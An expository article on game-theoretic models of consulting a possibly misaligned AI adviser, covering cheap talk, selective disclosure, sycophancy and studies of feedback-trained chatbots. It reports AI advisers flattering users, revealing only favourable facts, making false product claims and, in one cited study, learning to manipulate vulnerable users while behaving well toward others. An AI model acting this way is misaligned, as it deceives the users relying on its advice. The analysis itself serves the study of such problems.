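# AI advisers in game theory: how consulting a misaligned AI changes equilibria

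## How a game with an AI adviser is set up

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Economists have long used it to study advice. In the usual model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not, the two want somewhat different things, and the decision-maker has to judge how much to believe the expert. A newer family of models replaces the expert with an AI system, which a user can consult before she acts. This AI adviser has information that she lacks and may answer in ways that do not serve her, but it only sends messages, and she makes the decision.

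Economists traditionally modelled AI as a technology that lowers costs or sharpens the information people act on. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argued for treating it as a player with its own information and preferences, because the outcome of a game with AI can differ in kind from the outcome without it. Their framework is general enough to cover most later models.

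### One decision and its vocabulary

Suppose a user has to send an email and can write it in two ways, A and B. One of them is right, but she does not know which. She gains 5 if she picks the right one and loses 10 if she picks the wrong one. Her actions are A and B, and her payoffs are 5 and −10. The state, usually written ω, is which version is right. Her prior is the probability she gives each state before anyone advises her, here one half each.

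An adviser has private information when it knows more about the state than the player does. Suppose it recommends the right version 90% of the time, whichever version that is, and the player's prior probability that A is right is 0.5. When the adviser recommends A, she updates her prior by Bayes' rule. She multiplies it by the probability of that recommendation if A is right, then divides by the overall probability of the recommendation, which is also 0.5. Her posterior probability that A is right is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9.

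Suppose instead that the adviser is slanted towards A. It recommends A whenever A is right, and also in 60% of the cases where B is right. It sends the message "A" with probability 0.8 overall, so the same rule gives a posterior of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. If it sends the message "B", then B is certainly right, because this adviser never recommends B wrongly. The message "A" therefore implies a 90% chance that A is right when it comes from one adviser, and a 62.5% chance when it comes from another. What a message means depends on the adviser's strategy, which is its whole plan for what to write in each state.

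The user cannot interpret a message without a view of the adviser's strategy, and an adviser with its own aims takes her interpretation into account when choosing that strategy. An equilibrium resolves this circularity. It is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy, and the beliefs fit the strategies that the players actually use. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gives a typical formal version. The players update by Bayes' rule "wherever possible", and at every point in the game each player makes the best available choice given what they then believe. Updating is not always possible because an adviser may have messages that it never sends in equilibrium. Such a message has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero, and the modeller has to specify separately what the user would believe if she received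 it.

### The general model

In the framework of Immorlica and colleagues each user i has an AI that she can consult, and the game runs in a fixed order. Nature draws the state ω from a known distribution, and the users and their AIs each learn whatever they are in a position to learn about it. User i and her AI then exchange messages. The ordered record of these is the transcript, τ_i. When the conversation is over the user chooses her action, and everyone receives a payoff:

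user i: u_i(a, ω) − c_i(τ_i)

her AI: v_i(τ_i, ω)

In the first line, a stands for all the users' actions, so one user's result may depend on what the others do. With a single user, a is just her own action. The term c_i(τ_i) is the user's cost of the conversation, such as time spent writing prompts and reading replies. If she never opens the chat, her transcript is empty and this cost is zero.

The second line omits the user's action a because the AI's payoff depends on what it and the user wrote and on the true state, but not on what she does afterwards. This modeling choice follows how developers train these systems. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as training a language model to choose outputs that earn higher predicted scores from human evaluators. An evaluator scores a reply but does not usually find out what happened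 to somebody who acted on it. The state stays in the formula because a correct reply may score better than an incorrect one.

The AI's payoff, v_i(τ_i, ω), does not depend directly on whether the user follows its advice. This separates the framework from older models of delegation, where the agent takes the action itself, and of persuasion, where the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does, so every message is an attempt to influence her. The AI's payoff does depend on how the user replies, because her replies are part of the transcript τ_i, and that alone can make its answers differ from those that would help her most.

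A language model may not literally have a payoff. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) allows a literal reading of an AI's preferences, but also a metaphorical one, in which they describe no inner state and are merely a useful way to characterise behaviour. The game-theoretic models need only the metaphorical reading, but behaviour must be regular enough to support it, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models act much like textbook maximisers of expected utility, as well as work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. More important for what follows, they point out that developers cannot write down a complete reward, just as two firms cannot write a complete contract, so even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they optimise.

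### The email example

Immorlica and colleagues use the email decision to show that a user can sensibly consult an AI that is worse at the task than she is. If she thinks the decision through, she will always find the right version, but doing so lowers her payoff by 4. Consulting the adviser, which is right 90% of the time, lowers her payoff by 1.

| What the user does | Chance of being right | Expected value of the choice | Cost | Net payoff |
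|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Thinks it through | 100% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Consults the adviser and follows it | 90% | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Without an AI, she would think and get a payoff of 1. This is the no-adviser benchmark, the equilibrium payoff of the same game with nobody to consult. With the adviser, her payoff rises to 2.5, although she now sends the wrong email one time in ten instead of never. The value of her choices falls by 1.5, from 5 to 3.5, but she saves 3 in effort, so using the adviser is rational. Her errors may still annoy the people who receive her emails, and an employer who sees the errors but not the saved effort would conclude that the AI had made her worse at her job.

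Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, build a theory around this gap between net payoff and the quality of decisions. They prove that with only two possible states, AI advice never lowers the average quality of a rational user's decisions. The email example, where advice does lower it, doesn't contradict this theorem because it makes a different assumption about thinking. Chen and colleagues assume that the payoff a user gives up to learn depends on how much uncertainty the learning removes, so a user whom the adviser has already made 90% sure gives up little to become certain. In the email example, thinking reduces the user's payoff by a flat 4 however much she already knows, and after reading the advice she never finds it worthwhile.

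One can check this by subtracting 4 from her payoff for each bit of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, that her thinking removes, so that going from fifty-fifty to certainty still lowers her payoff by 4. She would then stop thinking when about 93% sure, whether or not she had consulted the adviser first. Its advice would save her effort without changing her error rate. The guarantee no longer holds with three states. Chen and colleagues construct a medical case in which the advice is decisive enough that the decision-maker stops ordering tests that would have improved her choice of treatment.

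### What a modeller has to decide

The framework leaves several things open, and most disagreements between results in this field go back to how the modeller has filled them in.

The adviser's payoff can depend on the user's actions as well as on the transcript. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the AI collects a fee each time the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds, so it gains from her decision to delegate. A shopping assistant whose provider (the company that builds it and can set how it answers) earns a commission on sales would have a stake in one particular action, the purchase. An adviser is "misaligned" if it does best under messages or actions other than those that are best for the user. Knowing that an adviser is misaligned is therefore of little use without also knowing which messages or actions it favors.

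Timing matters as much. Suppose the adviser with a slant towards A gets a higher payoff whenever the user picks A. If somebody fixes its answering rule before the state is known, and the user can rely on that rule, she can work out that a recommendation of A means a 62.5% chance that A is right. Economists call this commitment, and the theory of Bayesian persuasion assumes it. Now suppose that, with the same incentives, the adviser chooses its message after seeing the state, messages cost nothing and the user cannot verify them. Economists call this cheap talk. Nothing then holds the adviser to the 60%. If recommending A made her more likely to choose it, the adviser would recommend A every time, and its recommendation would carry no information.

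The setup also specifies what the user knows about the adviser's aims. A sophisticated user takes those aims into account when interpreting messages, while a naive one underestimates them or takes the answer at face value. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) sketches a model of advisers that lean towards what the user already thinks. In that model, the size of the lean makes no difference as long as users anticipate it, because they can correct for it and recover the information in the message. Arghal and colleagues model a user between sophisticated and naive, who does not know whether her AI is honest but assigns a probability to its honesty and revises it as she sees results. Such a user can be wrong about her particular adviser even if her beliefs are right on average.

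Finally, other people may respond to her having an adviser. A doctor or financial planner who expects a client to ask a chatbot for a second opinion may change their own advice. In the model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), the professional shifts the recommendation in the opposite direction from what the AI will predictably suggest. A model with one user and one AI omits all of this.

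### Why an adviser she can ignore cannot hurt her

If a user faces no other players besides the adviser, knows its strategy, and can ignore its advice without penalty, then having the adviser cannot lower her expected payoff, however misaligned it is.

To see why, write μ(ω) for her prior and let her choose among actions a with payoff u(a, ω). (In the email case there are three: send A, send B, or think first and then send the right one, which pays 1 in either state.) Without an adviser she picks the action that is best on average, call it a₀, and gets

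V₀ = max_a Σ_ω μ(ω) u(a, ω).

With an adviser she first sees a message m, which arrives with probability P(m) and moves her belief to μ(ω | m). She then picks the best action for that belief, so her expected payoff is

V₁ = Σ_m P(m) max_a Σ_ω μ(ω | m) u(a, ω).

After each message a₀ is still available, so the maximum is at least what a₀ would give at that belief. Replace the maximum by a₀ throughout, and V₁ is at least

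Σ_m P(m) Σ_ω μ(ω | m) u(a₀, ω).

Her posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, average to her prior: Σ_m P(m) μ(ω | m) = μ(ω). The last expression therefore equals Σ_ω μ(ω) u(a₀, ω), which is V₀. Hence V₁ ≥ V₀, and V₁ is strictly larger if she might receive a message that would make her prefer another action to a₀.

If consulting lowers her payoff by c, she consults only when V₁ − c exceeds V₀, and otherwise she gets V₀. In long conversations, too, her expected payoff in equilibrium is at least V₀, because her strategy is a best reply to the adviser's and she can always choose not to consult and do what she would have done anyway.

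The proof does not use the adviser's payoff. Misalignment can remove information from the adviser's messages, but at worst it makes the adviser useless to this user. For example, if the slanted adviser is free, the user sends B whenever it recommends B (probability 0.2, payoff 5) and thinks for herself whenever it recommends A (probability 0.8, payoff 1). Her expected payoff is 1.8, compared with 1 without the adviser. If consulting it costs 1, her expected payoff from doing so is only 0.8, so she does not consult it and gets 1.

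Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after a note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds earlier versions in Savage's work of 1954 and in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a racing tip. The bettor should listen even if she doesn't think the tip is reliable, since a tip she rightly distrusts won't change her bet. But they add that a tip may still mislead her on the day. The theorem is about expected payoffs, and one in ten users who follow the 90% adviser ends up at −11 after the fee. The benchmark also doesn't compare the adviser with a better one. A free adviser that was right 90% of the time would give the email user 3.5, while the slanted one gives her 1.8. She can reasonably mind the difference of 1.7 even though she is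 better off than she was alone.

Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail for a perfectly rational person. In their example, someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has sixty possible positions, and can tell only that the hand is at one of three neighbouring positions. If the hand points to 53, she can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. Wherever the hand points, her glance supports the wrong answer to "odd or even?", so she always loses if she bets on what she saw. The example depends on her not knowing exactly which evidence she has received. That problem seems unlikely to arise with a written transcript, because the user can reread it.

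### Where harm has to come from

If a user does end up worse off for having an adviser, then, one of the assumptions in the proof must have failed.

The first is that her beliefs about the adviser are correct. Suppose the slanted adviser costs 1, and the user mistakes it for the unbiased one, which is right 90% of the time. She expects 2.5, so she consults it and follows its advice. But it is right only 70% of the time, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 1, or −0.5, compared with the 1 she would have had on her own. Arghal and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where a user who takes the AI's reports at face value can do worse than with no AI. A user who understands how the AI reports and correctly judges how common honest and able AIs are avoids the part of the loss that comes from misplaced trust, but she still lacks the information that the reports no longer carry.

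Correct beliefs include beliefs about oneself. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the decision-maker is certain she will update properly and then choose the best action. A user who knows that a fluent answer tends to persuade her, even when she has decided to discount it, may have good reason not to ask.

She must also be free to ignore the advice. If her employer required her to send whichever version the slanted adviser picked, she would get 0.5 even with no fee, half of what she earns by thinking, and understanding the slant perfectly would not help her. The same applies to a fee that she cannot decline. Skyrms notes a less obvious condition, that the actions open to her after the consultation must be equivalent to those she had before it. In his example of a violation, Costello lights a match to make sure that it is dry, which uses it up. With an AI adviser, the more likely violation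 is that thinking for herself becomes harder. A user who has let the adviser write her emails for two years may find that thinking one through now lowers her payoff by 6 instead of 4.

The last assumption is that nobody else reacts. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and split it if they make the same choice. Neither knows where it is, so each expects 1/2. If an AI tells only one of them, her expected payoff rises to 3/4, because she always finds the treasure and has to split it half the time. If the AI's advice is public, both choose the right place and each gets 1/2, so she gains nothing from the advice even though it is accurate and she is free to ignore it.

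An adviser's information can also leave the player who receives it worse off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses a textbook case of two firms that make the same product. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead has an adviser that truthfully reports the rival's output before the firm chooses its own, and the rival knows this, the rival makes 6 units. The advised firm's best reply is 3 units, which brings the price down to 3. The advised firm then earns 9, while the rival earns 18.

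This firm understands its adviser perfectly, and the adviser shares its goals. The firm would like to convince the rival that it will ignore the report and make 4 units as before. But once the rival has made 6, the firm earns 8 by making 4 and 9 by making 3, so its promise to ignore the report is not credible, and the rival knows it. If the rival had not known about the adviser, it would have kept making 4, and the report would have done no harm.

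## Advisers rewarded for seeming helpful

In the general framework, an adviser's payoff depends on the conversation and the true state, but the framework doesn't specify which conversations should be rewarded. One obvious option is to reward advice that looks useful to the user, and developers do judge chatbots partly on perceived helpfulness. But this aim can differ from the user's own. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* gives a small example in which the advice is worth nothing to the user, even though the adviser never states anything false and she understands its incentives perfectly.

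### The two-product example

A user is choosing between two products. Product A always gives her a payoff of 0. Product B has two features, each independently equally likely to be 1 or 0. It gives her a payoff of 2 if both features are 1 and −1 otherwise. The adviser knows both features and the user knows neither. If she asks, the adviser reveals exactly one feature, because in practice no adviser can pass on everything it knows. It would face an infinite penalty for a false report, so it always tells the truth.

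Without advice, B is worth 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.25 on average, so she buys A and gets 0, the no-adviser benchmark.

The adviser's payoff is the amount by which the revealed feature would improve her choice if the other feature still counted as fifty-fifty. If the adviser reveals a 0, B is certainly worth −1 and she buys A, as she would have done anyway, so the adviser scores 0. If it reveals a 1, B appears to be worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and the adviser scores 0.5 whichever product she then buys.

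The adviser therefore reveals a 1 whenever there is one, which is in three of the four possible states. A user who knows this learns from a 1 only that the state is not (0,0). Three equally likely states remain. B yields 2 in one of them and −1 in the other two, so its expected payoff is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, no better than A. If the adviser reveals a 0, she buys A. Her expected payoff is 0 either way, the same as without an adviser.

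The problem comes from scoring each feature as though the adviser could not choose which one to show. When the state is (1,0), revealing the 0 would give her enough information to decide, but the adviser scores higher by revealing the 1.

The result of exactly zero also depends on how the adviser breaks a tie. When both features are 1, it scores 0.5 whichever it reveals, and the calculation assumes that it reveals each feature half the time. If it always revealed the first feature in that state, a report that the second feature is 1 would mean that the first is 0. A report that the first is 1 would leave even odds that B is good. The advice would then be worth 0.25. The adviser's payoff gives it no reason to adopt or avoid this habit.

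### Other ways to choose the feature

I used the same numbers to calculate what other rules would be worth to her. These comparisons, and those in the rest of the two-product example, are mine and do not come from Immorlica and colleagues.

Suppose the adviser reveals a feature at random. Half the time it is a 1, and B is then really worth 0.5 on average, because the adviser did not select the good news. The advice is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose the adviser reveals a 0 whenever there is one. She sees a 1 only when both features are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so she buys B exactly when it pays 2. This advice is worth 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, as much as knowing both features.

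| Rule | How often the user sees a 1 | Adviser's average score | Value to a user who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal a 1 if there is one | 75% | 0.375 | 0 |
| Reveal a random feature | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reveal a 0 if there is one | 25% | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The score ranks the three rules in the reverse order of their value to her.

A more sophisticated rater doesn't fix this if the rater still has to score the advice before anybody has bought anything. Suppose the rater knows the adviser's strategy and scores each message by what it implies. If the adviser sometimes revealed the 0 in the mixed states, a 1 would be good news and would earn a positive score. The adviser would then do better by always revealing the 1 in those states, and a 1 would no longer be good news. As long as the adviser treats the two features alike, the only equilibrium is the original one, in which the advice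 is worthless.

### When a naive user loses

With a prize of 2, a user who takes every 1 at face value buys B three times out of four and breaks even on average. If the prize falls to 1.8, she loses on average.

The adviser now scores 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 for a 1 and still 0 for a 0, so it behaves as before. After a 1, B is actually worth 1/3 × 1.8 − 2/3 × 1, or about −0.07. A sophisticated user works this out, ignores the advice, buys A and gets 0. A naive user believes that B is worth 0.4 and buys it. Two thirds of these purchases turn out badly, so she loses 0.05 per consultation on average and would be better off with no adviser, even though everything it told her was true.

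The sophisticated user avoids that loss, but she misses out on the 1/4 × 1.8 = 0.45 that the advice would now be worth to her if the adviser revealed a 0 whenever there was one.

### How closely user ratings resemble this payoff

In practice, the closest equivalent to the adviser's payoff is the thumbs-up button, which a user usually presses before acting on the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company had launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, even though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly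 off.

The user ratings were only one part of the reward, however. OpenAI also trains on signals for whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its published rules. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy (leaning towards what the user already believes). An adviser with this mixture of rewards has a weaker incentive to look helpful than the one in the example, which aims only to look helpful once it has told the truth.

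In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. An AI classifier flagged those that might leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that were not really their own. Flagged conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's suggestions against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it.

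This is roughly what one would expect if people rate advice highly until they discover what it led to. But part of the pattern arises because the classifier uses expressions of regret to help identify the last group. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer, so they can't establish that users prefer the worse advice.

Developers also usually reward the answers that a preference model predicts people will prefer, rather than training directly on raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick among them. Picking more selectively barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This reward was less slanted toward such answers than users' own ratings, but it did not correct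 the problem. The two-product payoff therefore describes raw ratings better than the full reward used to train a current assistant.

The real problem may be worse in one respect than the example, where the adviser treats all users alike. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards the rest, so a provider that looked at average conversations would see little wrong.

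### Rating the advice after the outcome

Immorlica and colleagues suggest in passing that users could be asked how satisfied they are only after they have acted. This fully solves the problem in the two-product example if the adviser's payoff is whatever the user ends up with. In state (1,0), revealing the 1 leads her to buy B and lose 1, while revealing the 0 leads her to buy A and get 0. The adviser now prefers to reveal the 0, and its advice becomes worth 0.5. (It would have no reason to change if she ignored every message, but any chance that she acts on a 1 is enough.) The remedy makes the adviser's payoff depend on her action, which is safe here because its payoff is the same as hers.

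*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea of rating shopping chatbots after the outcome is known. It argues that people who rate a conversation immediately have to predict how things will turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by raising their expectations. People who have seen the outcome don't need to predict it. Letting real people make thousands of bad purchases would be slow and harmful, so the method uses a language model to simulate the purchase and its result, and shows these to the rater first. The simulation can leave out the chatbot's sales talk, so that praising a product doesn't improve its simulated result.

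In the experiments, a customer needs some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot knows the features of three products. The customer's true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product she buys lacks the feature. If the product has it, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. A large language model played both customer and rater during training. One small chatbot trained on immediate ratings got an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. When trained on ratings given in hindsight, the same model got a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

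Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of another small model:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers chose to keep or return the product) | 64% | 23% |

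A provider that looked only at the first row would see no difference between the chatbots. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, like the naive user when the prize is 1.8. But that chatbot made false claims, for example that televisions had 8K resolution, whereas the adviser in the example misleads only by selection. The participants also chose their questions from a short menu and received pre-written answers, so they had little chance to detect the false claims.

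The test is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the task suits the remedy unusually well because a buyer finds out at once whether her television has the right resolution. Many consequences of advice arrive later, and Liang and colleagues derive a bound on how much a rating can miss. Suppose a user's payoff can vary by 1 in each period and she discounts each period by a factor of 0.9, so that her total payoff can vary by 10. A rating after ten periods can miss up to 0.9¹¹ / 0.1, or about 3.1, of that 10. A rating after fifty periods can miss less than 0.05, but few providers would wait that long to train a model.

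Users never discover some mistakes. In the human study, participants who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating, so an adviser that talked people out of good purchases would look better in hindsight than it deserved. Similarly, most of the users in Anthropic's data who had adopted false beliefs expressed continued belief in them, and might well give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later.

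There is less evidence on hindsight ratings in ordinary life. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer, then prompts them again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on it. In a two-week trial with eight people, the second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs of ratings and rose in eight. The fall in trust fits the theory, but the p-value of 0.045 is weak support because the 71 pairs came from eight people and trust was one of five qualities tested. Such ratings were also awkward to collect. Only 71 of the 182 recorded conversations received both ratings, the extension missed conversations on phones, and it had to read users' email to time the second prompt.

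Whether the user followed the advice is an easier signal for a provider to use, but it can be a poor guide to whether the advice helped. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of that group said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no higher than that of a control group who had chatted with it about hobbies. A provider that counted followed advice as good advice would have recorded a large success where the trial found no lasting benefit. However, well-being is a blunt measure of whether somebody made the right decision about a job, and one conversation may be too little to change it.

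### Value lost through wording

The two-product adviser can choose only which fact to reveal, but a real adviser also chooses the words, and a reader may decide badly even when she has all the facts she needs. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this rhetorical misalignment and define it by comparing three expected payoffs. R₀ is what the user gets by acting on what she already knew, R* is what a perfectly rational reader would get from the adviser's message, and R is what the user actually gets from it. The information is worth R* − R₀, and R* − R is the part of that value the user loses because of how the adviser presented the information.

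For example, take the adviser that reveals a 0 whenever there is one, with the prize back at 2. Here R₀ is 0 and R* is 0.5. Suppose the adviser words its report of a 1 so hesitantly that the user buys B only half the time when she should. Then R is 0.25, so the wording halves the value of the information to her. If the wording is bad enough, R can fall below R₀, because the guarantee against harm applies only to a user who chooses the best action after each message.

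Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases. That rate ranged from zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 6.6% for a small open model. One participant correctly judged that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because the patient could hear well, then changed the answer after the AI raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss.

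These harmful switches don't measure R* − R, because the models differed in what they said as well as how they said it, and 35% of their answers were wrong. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it when the model's answer was wrong, and 5.6% did so when the model's answer was right. The 5.6% looks more like an effect of presentation, since the model had recommended the correct answer. But some people change a right answer whenever they reconsider a question, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without AI.

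Cheng and colleagues used simulations to separate wording from information. They gave every model the same pool of neutrally worded facts for each question and had it write an analysis. Another language model then read the analysis twice, once instructed to reason like a Bayesian and once instructed to show common human biases. The difference in accuracy between the two readings is a proxy for R* − R.

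| Model that wrote the analysis | Rational reader | Biased reader | Loss (points) | Loss when the model also chose the facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.1 | 6.3 |

When the facts were fixed, a small model's wording of the analysis led the biased reader to give about six fewer correct answers per hundred, while a large model's wording barely reduced the number. Large models reduced the reader's accuracy more when they also chose the facts.

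Even these figures reflect more than wording. The rational reader's accuracy ranged from 93.6% down to 74.9% across the eight models, but it would have been about the same for each if all the analyses had carried the same information. The smaller models evidently dropped or garbled some of the facts. The biased reader was also instructed to be biased, so it might have done worse than the rational one on plain text too. The value human readers lose through wording alone remains unmeasured.

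The simulations offer little evidence that training on ratings causes whatever loss there is, even though persuasive wording tends to please raters. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of four open models before and after training on people's or AI judges' preferences between answers. The gap between the two readers shrank in three of the models, in one case from 7.7 points to 0.8, and grew in the fourth from 3.9 points to 5.5.

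## Advisers that want a different action and cannot commit to a policy

An adviser rewarded for seeming helpful has no stake in what the user does after the conversation. But if its provider earns fees on a product, the adviser does have a stake, and it may prefer a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the user. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced economists' standard model of such advice, in which the adviser is a human expert. The model is one of cheap talk, so the adviser cannot commit to a rule for answering.

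### The model

Suppose a user is deciding what share of her savings to put into a fund. The state ω is the share that would be best for her, and before she gets any advice she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The adviser knows ω. Its provider earns a fee on money in the fund, so the adviser would like her to invest a bit more, ω + b. The number b is its bias. If she invests a share a, the payoffs are

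user: −(a − ω)²

adviser: −(a − ω − b)²

Both sides know these formulas, including the size of b. Because losses are squared, the user's best reply to any message is to invest the average of the states in which the adviser would have sent it. Without an adviser, she invests 0.5, and her average loss is the variance of ω, 1/12 (about 0.0833), which is the no-adviser benchmark.

### Why honesty unravels

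Let b be 0.08, and suppose the user believes whatever the adviser reports. When the best share for her is 0.50, the adviser does best by reporting 0.58. If she comes to expect this and subtracts 0.08 from every report, the adviser does best by reporting 0.66, which she will read as 0.58. Under any code that reveals the state exactly, the adviser can send the message for a state 0.08 higher and get the action it wants, so no such code is an equilibrium.

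The argument works only if the states are close together. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. Suppose the state is 0 and the user believes the adviser. An honest report leads her to an action 3/16 below the one the adviser wants, while a report of 1/4 leads her to an action only 1/16 above it, so the adviser lies. If the bias were below 1/8, half the distance between states, the adviser would tell the truth, because even the smallest lie would move her action further from the one the adviser wants. A mildly biased adviser may therefore answer honestly when asked which of four plans suits the user, but not when asked for an exact percentage.

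### How vague advice can be credible

Suppose the adviser reports only whether ω is below t ("low") or above it ("high"). The user invests t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high", and the adviser sends the message that brings her investment closer to ω + 0.08. For it to switch messages exactly at t, its ideal investment there, t + 0.08, must be halfway between the two. This gives t = 0.34, so the user invests 0.17 or 0.67, and the halfway point is 0.42, which equals t + 0.08. The adviser still wants her to invest 0.08 more than she would if she knew ω, but it can exaggerate only by moving her from 0.17 to 0.67. When ω is below 0.34, it reports "low" because 0.67 is further from its ideal than 0.17 is.

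The same reasoning works for any number of intervals N. Let interval j have length ℓ_j and end at t_j. The user invests the midpoint of whichever interval the adviser reports. The midpoints on either side of t_j are t_j − ℓ_j/2 and t_j + ℓ_(j+1)/2, so the point halfway between them is t_j + (ℓ_(j+1) − ℓ_j)/4. An adviser at the boundary is indifferent if this equals its ideal action, t_j + b, which means that

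ℓ_(j+1) = ℓ_j + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so the advice gets vaguer as the state rises. The lengths have to add up to 1:

Nℓ_1 + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if N(N − 1) is less than 1/(2b). When b = 0.08, that limit is 6.25, so there can be at most three intervals, since N(N − 1) is 6 for three intervals and 12 for four. Their lengths are about 0.013, 0.333 and 0.653, and the user invests about 0.007, 0.180 or 0.673, depending on which interval the adviser reports. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two intervals are impossible, so the adviser can't give her any information.

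Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium divides the states into intervals like this, for a wider class of preferences and priors. (Their existence proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired, but the theorem was correct.) In the fund example, the number of intervals is limited because any two shares that the adviser's messages can lead her to invest must be at least 2b apart, and only so many such shares fit between 0 and 1. At the state where the adviser switches from one share to the other, its ideal is halfway between them. That ideal is b above the state, and the lower share cannot be above the state because it is an average of states below it. The lower share is therefore at least b below the halfway point, which puts the two shares at least 2b apart.

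### What the advice is worth

When the user knows only that ω is in an interval of length ℓ, her average squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so her overall loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. The adviser's loss is always b² higher than hers, because her errors average zero and it wants her action to be b above ω. The first three rows below are the equilibria for b = 0.08, and the last two are not.

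| | User's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling (one interval) | 0.0833 | 0.0897 |
| Two intervals | 0.0272 | 0.0336 |
| Three intervals | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| Full revelation | 0 | 0.0064 |
| User believes reports of ω + 0.08 | 0.0061 | 0.0002 |

The best equilibrium removes about two thirds of the loss she would have on her own. Her typical error (the square root of the average loss) falls from 29 percentage points to 16. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the first dividing line, because the third interval is so short.

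The adviser would also be better off under full revelation, where it loses 0.0064 instead of 0.0327. Its bias gains it nothing on average in any equilibrium, because she allows for it. It would therefore benefit if it could commit to honesty in advance, but once it has seen the state, it always has a reason to distort its report.

The naive user in the last row believes every report, so she invests 0.08 too much (or everything, if ω is above 0.92). She loses far less from this than a sophisticated user loses from vague reports. With these preferences, the naive user does better than a sophisticated one does in any equilibrium until b reaches about 0.33. In the two-product example, with a prize of 1.8, naivety made the user worse off than having no adviser. It helps here because the adviser wants nearly the same action as she does and gives her precise information as long as she doesn't correct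 for its bias.

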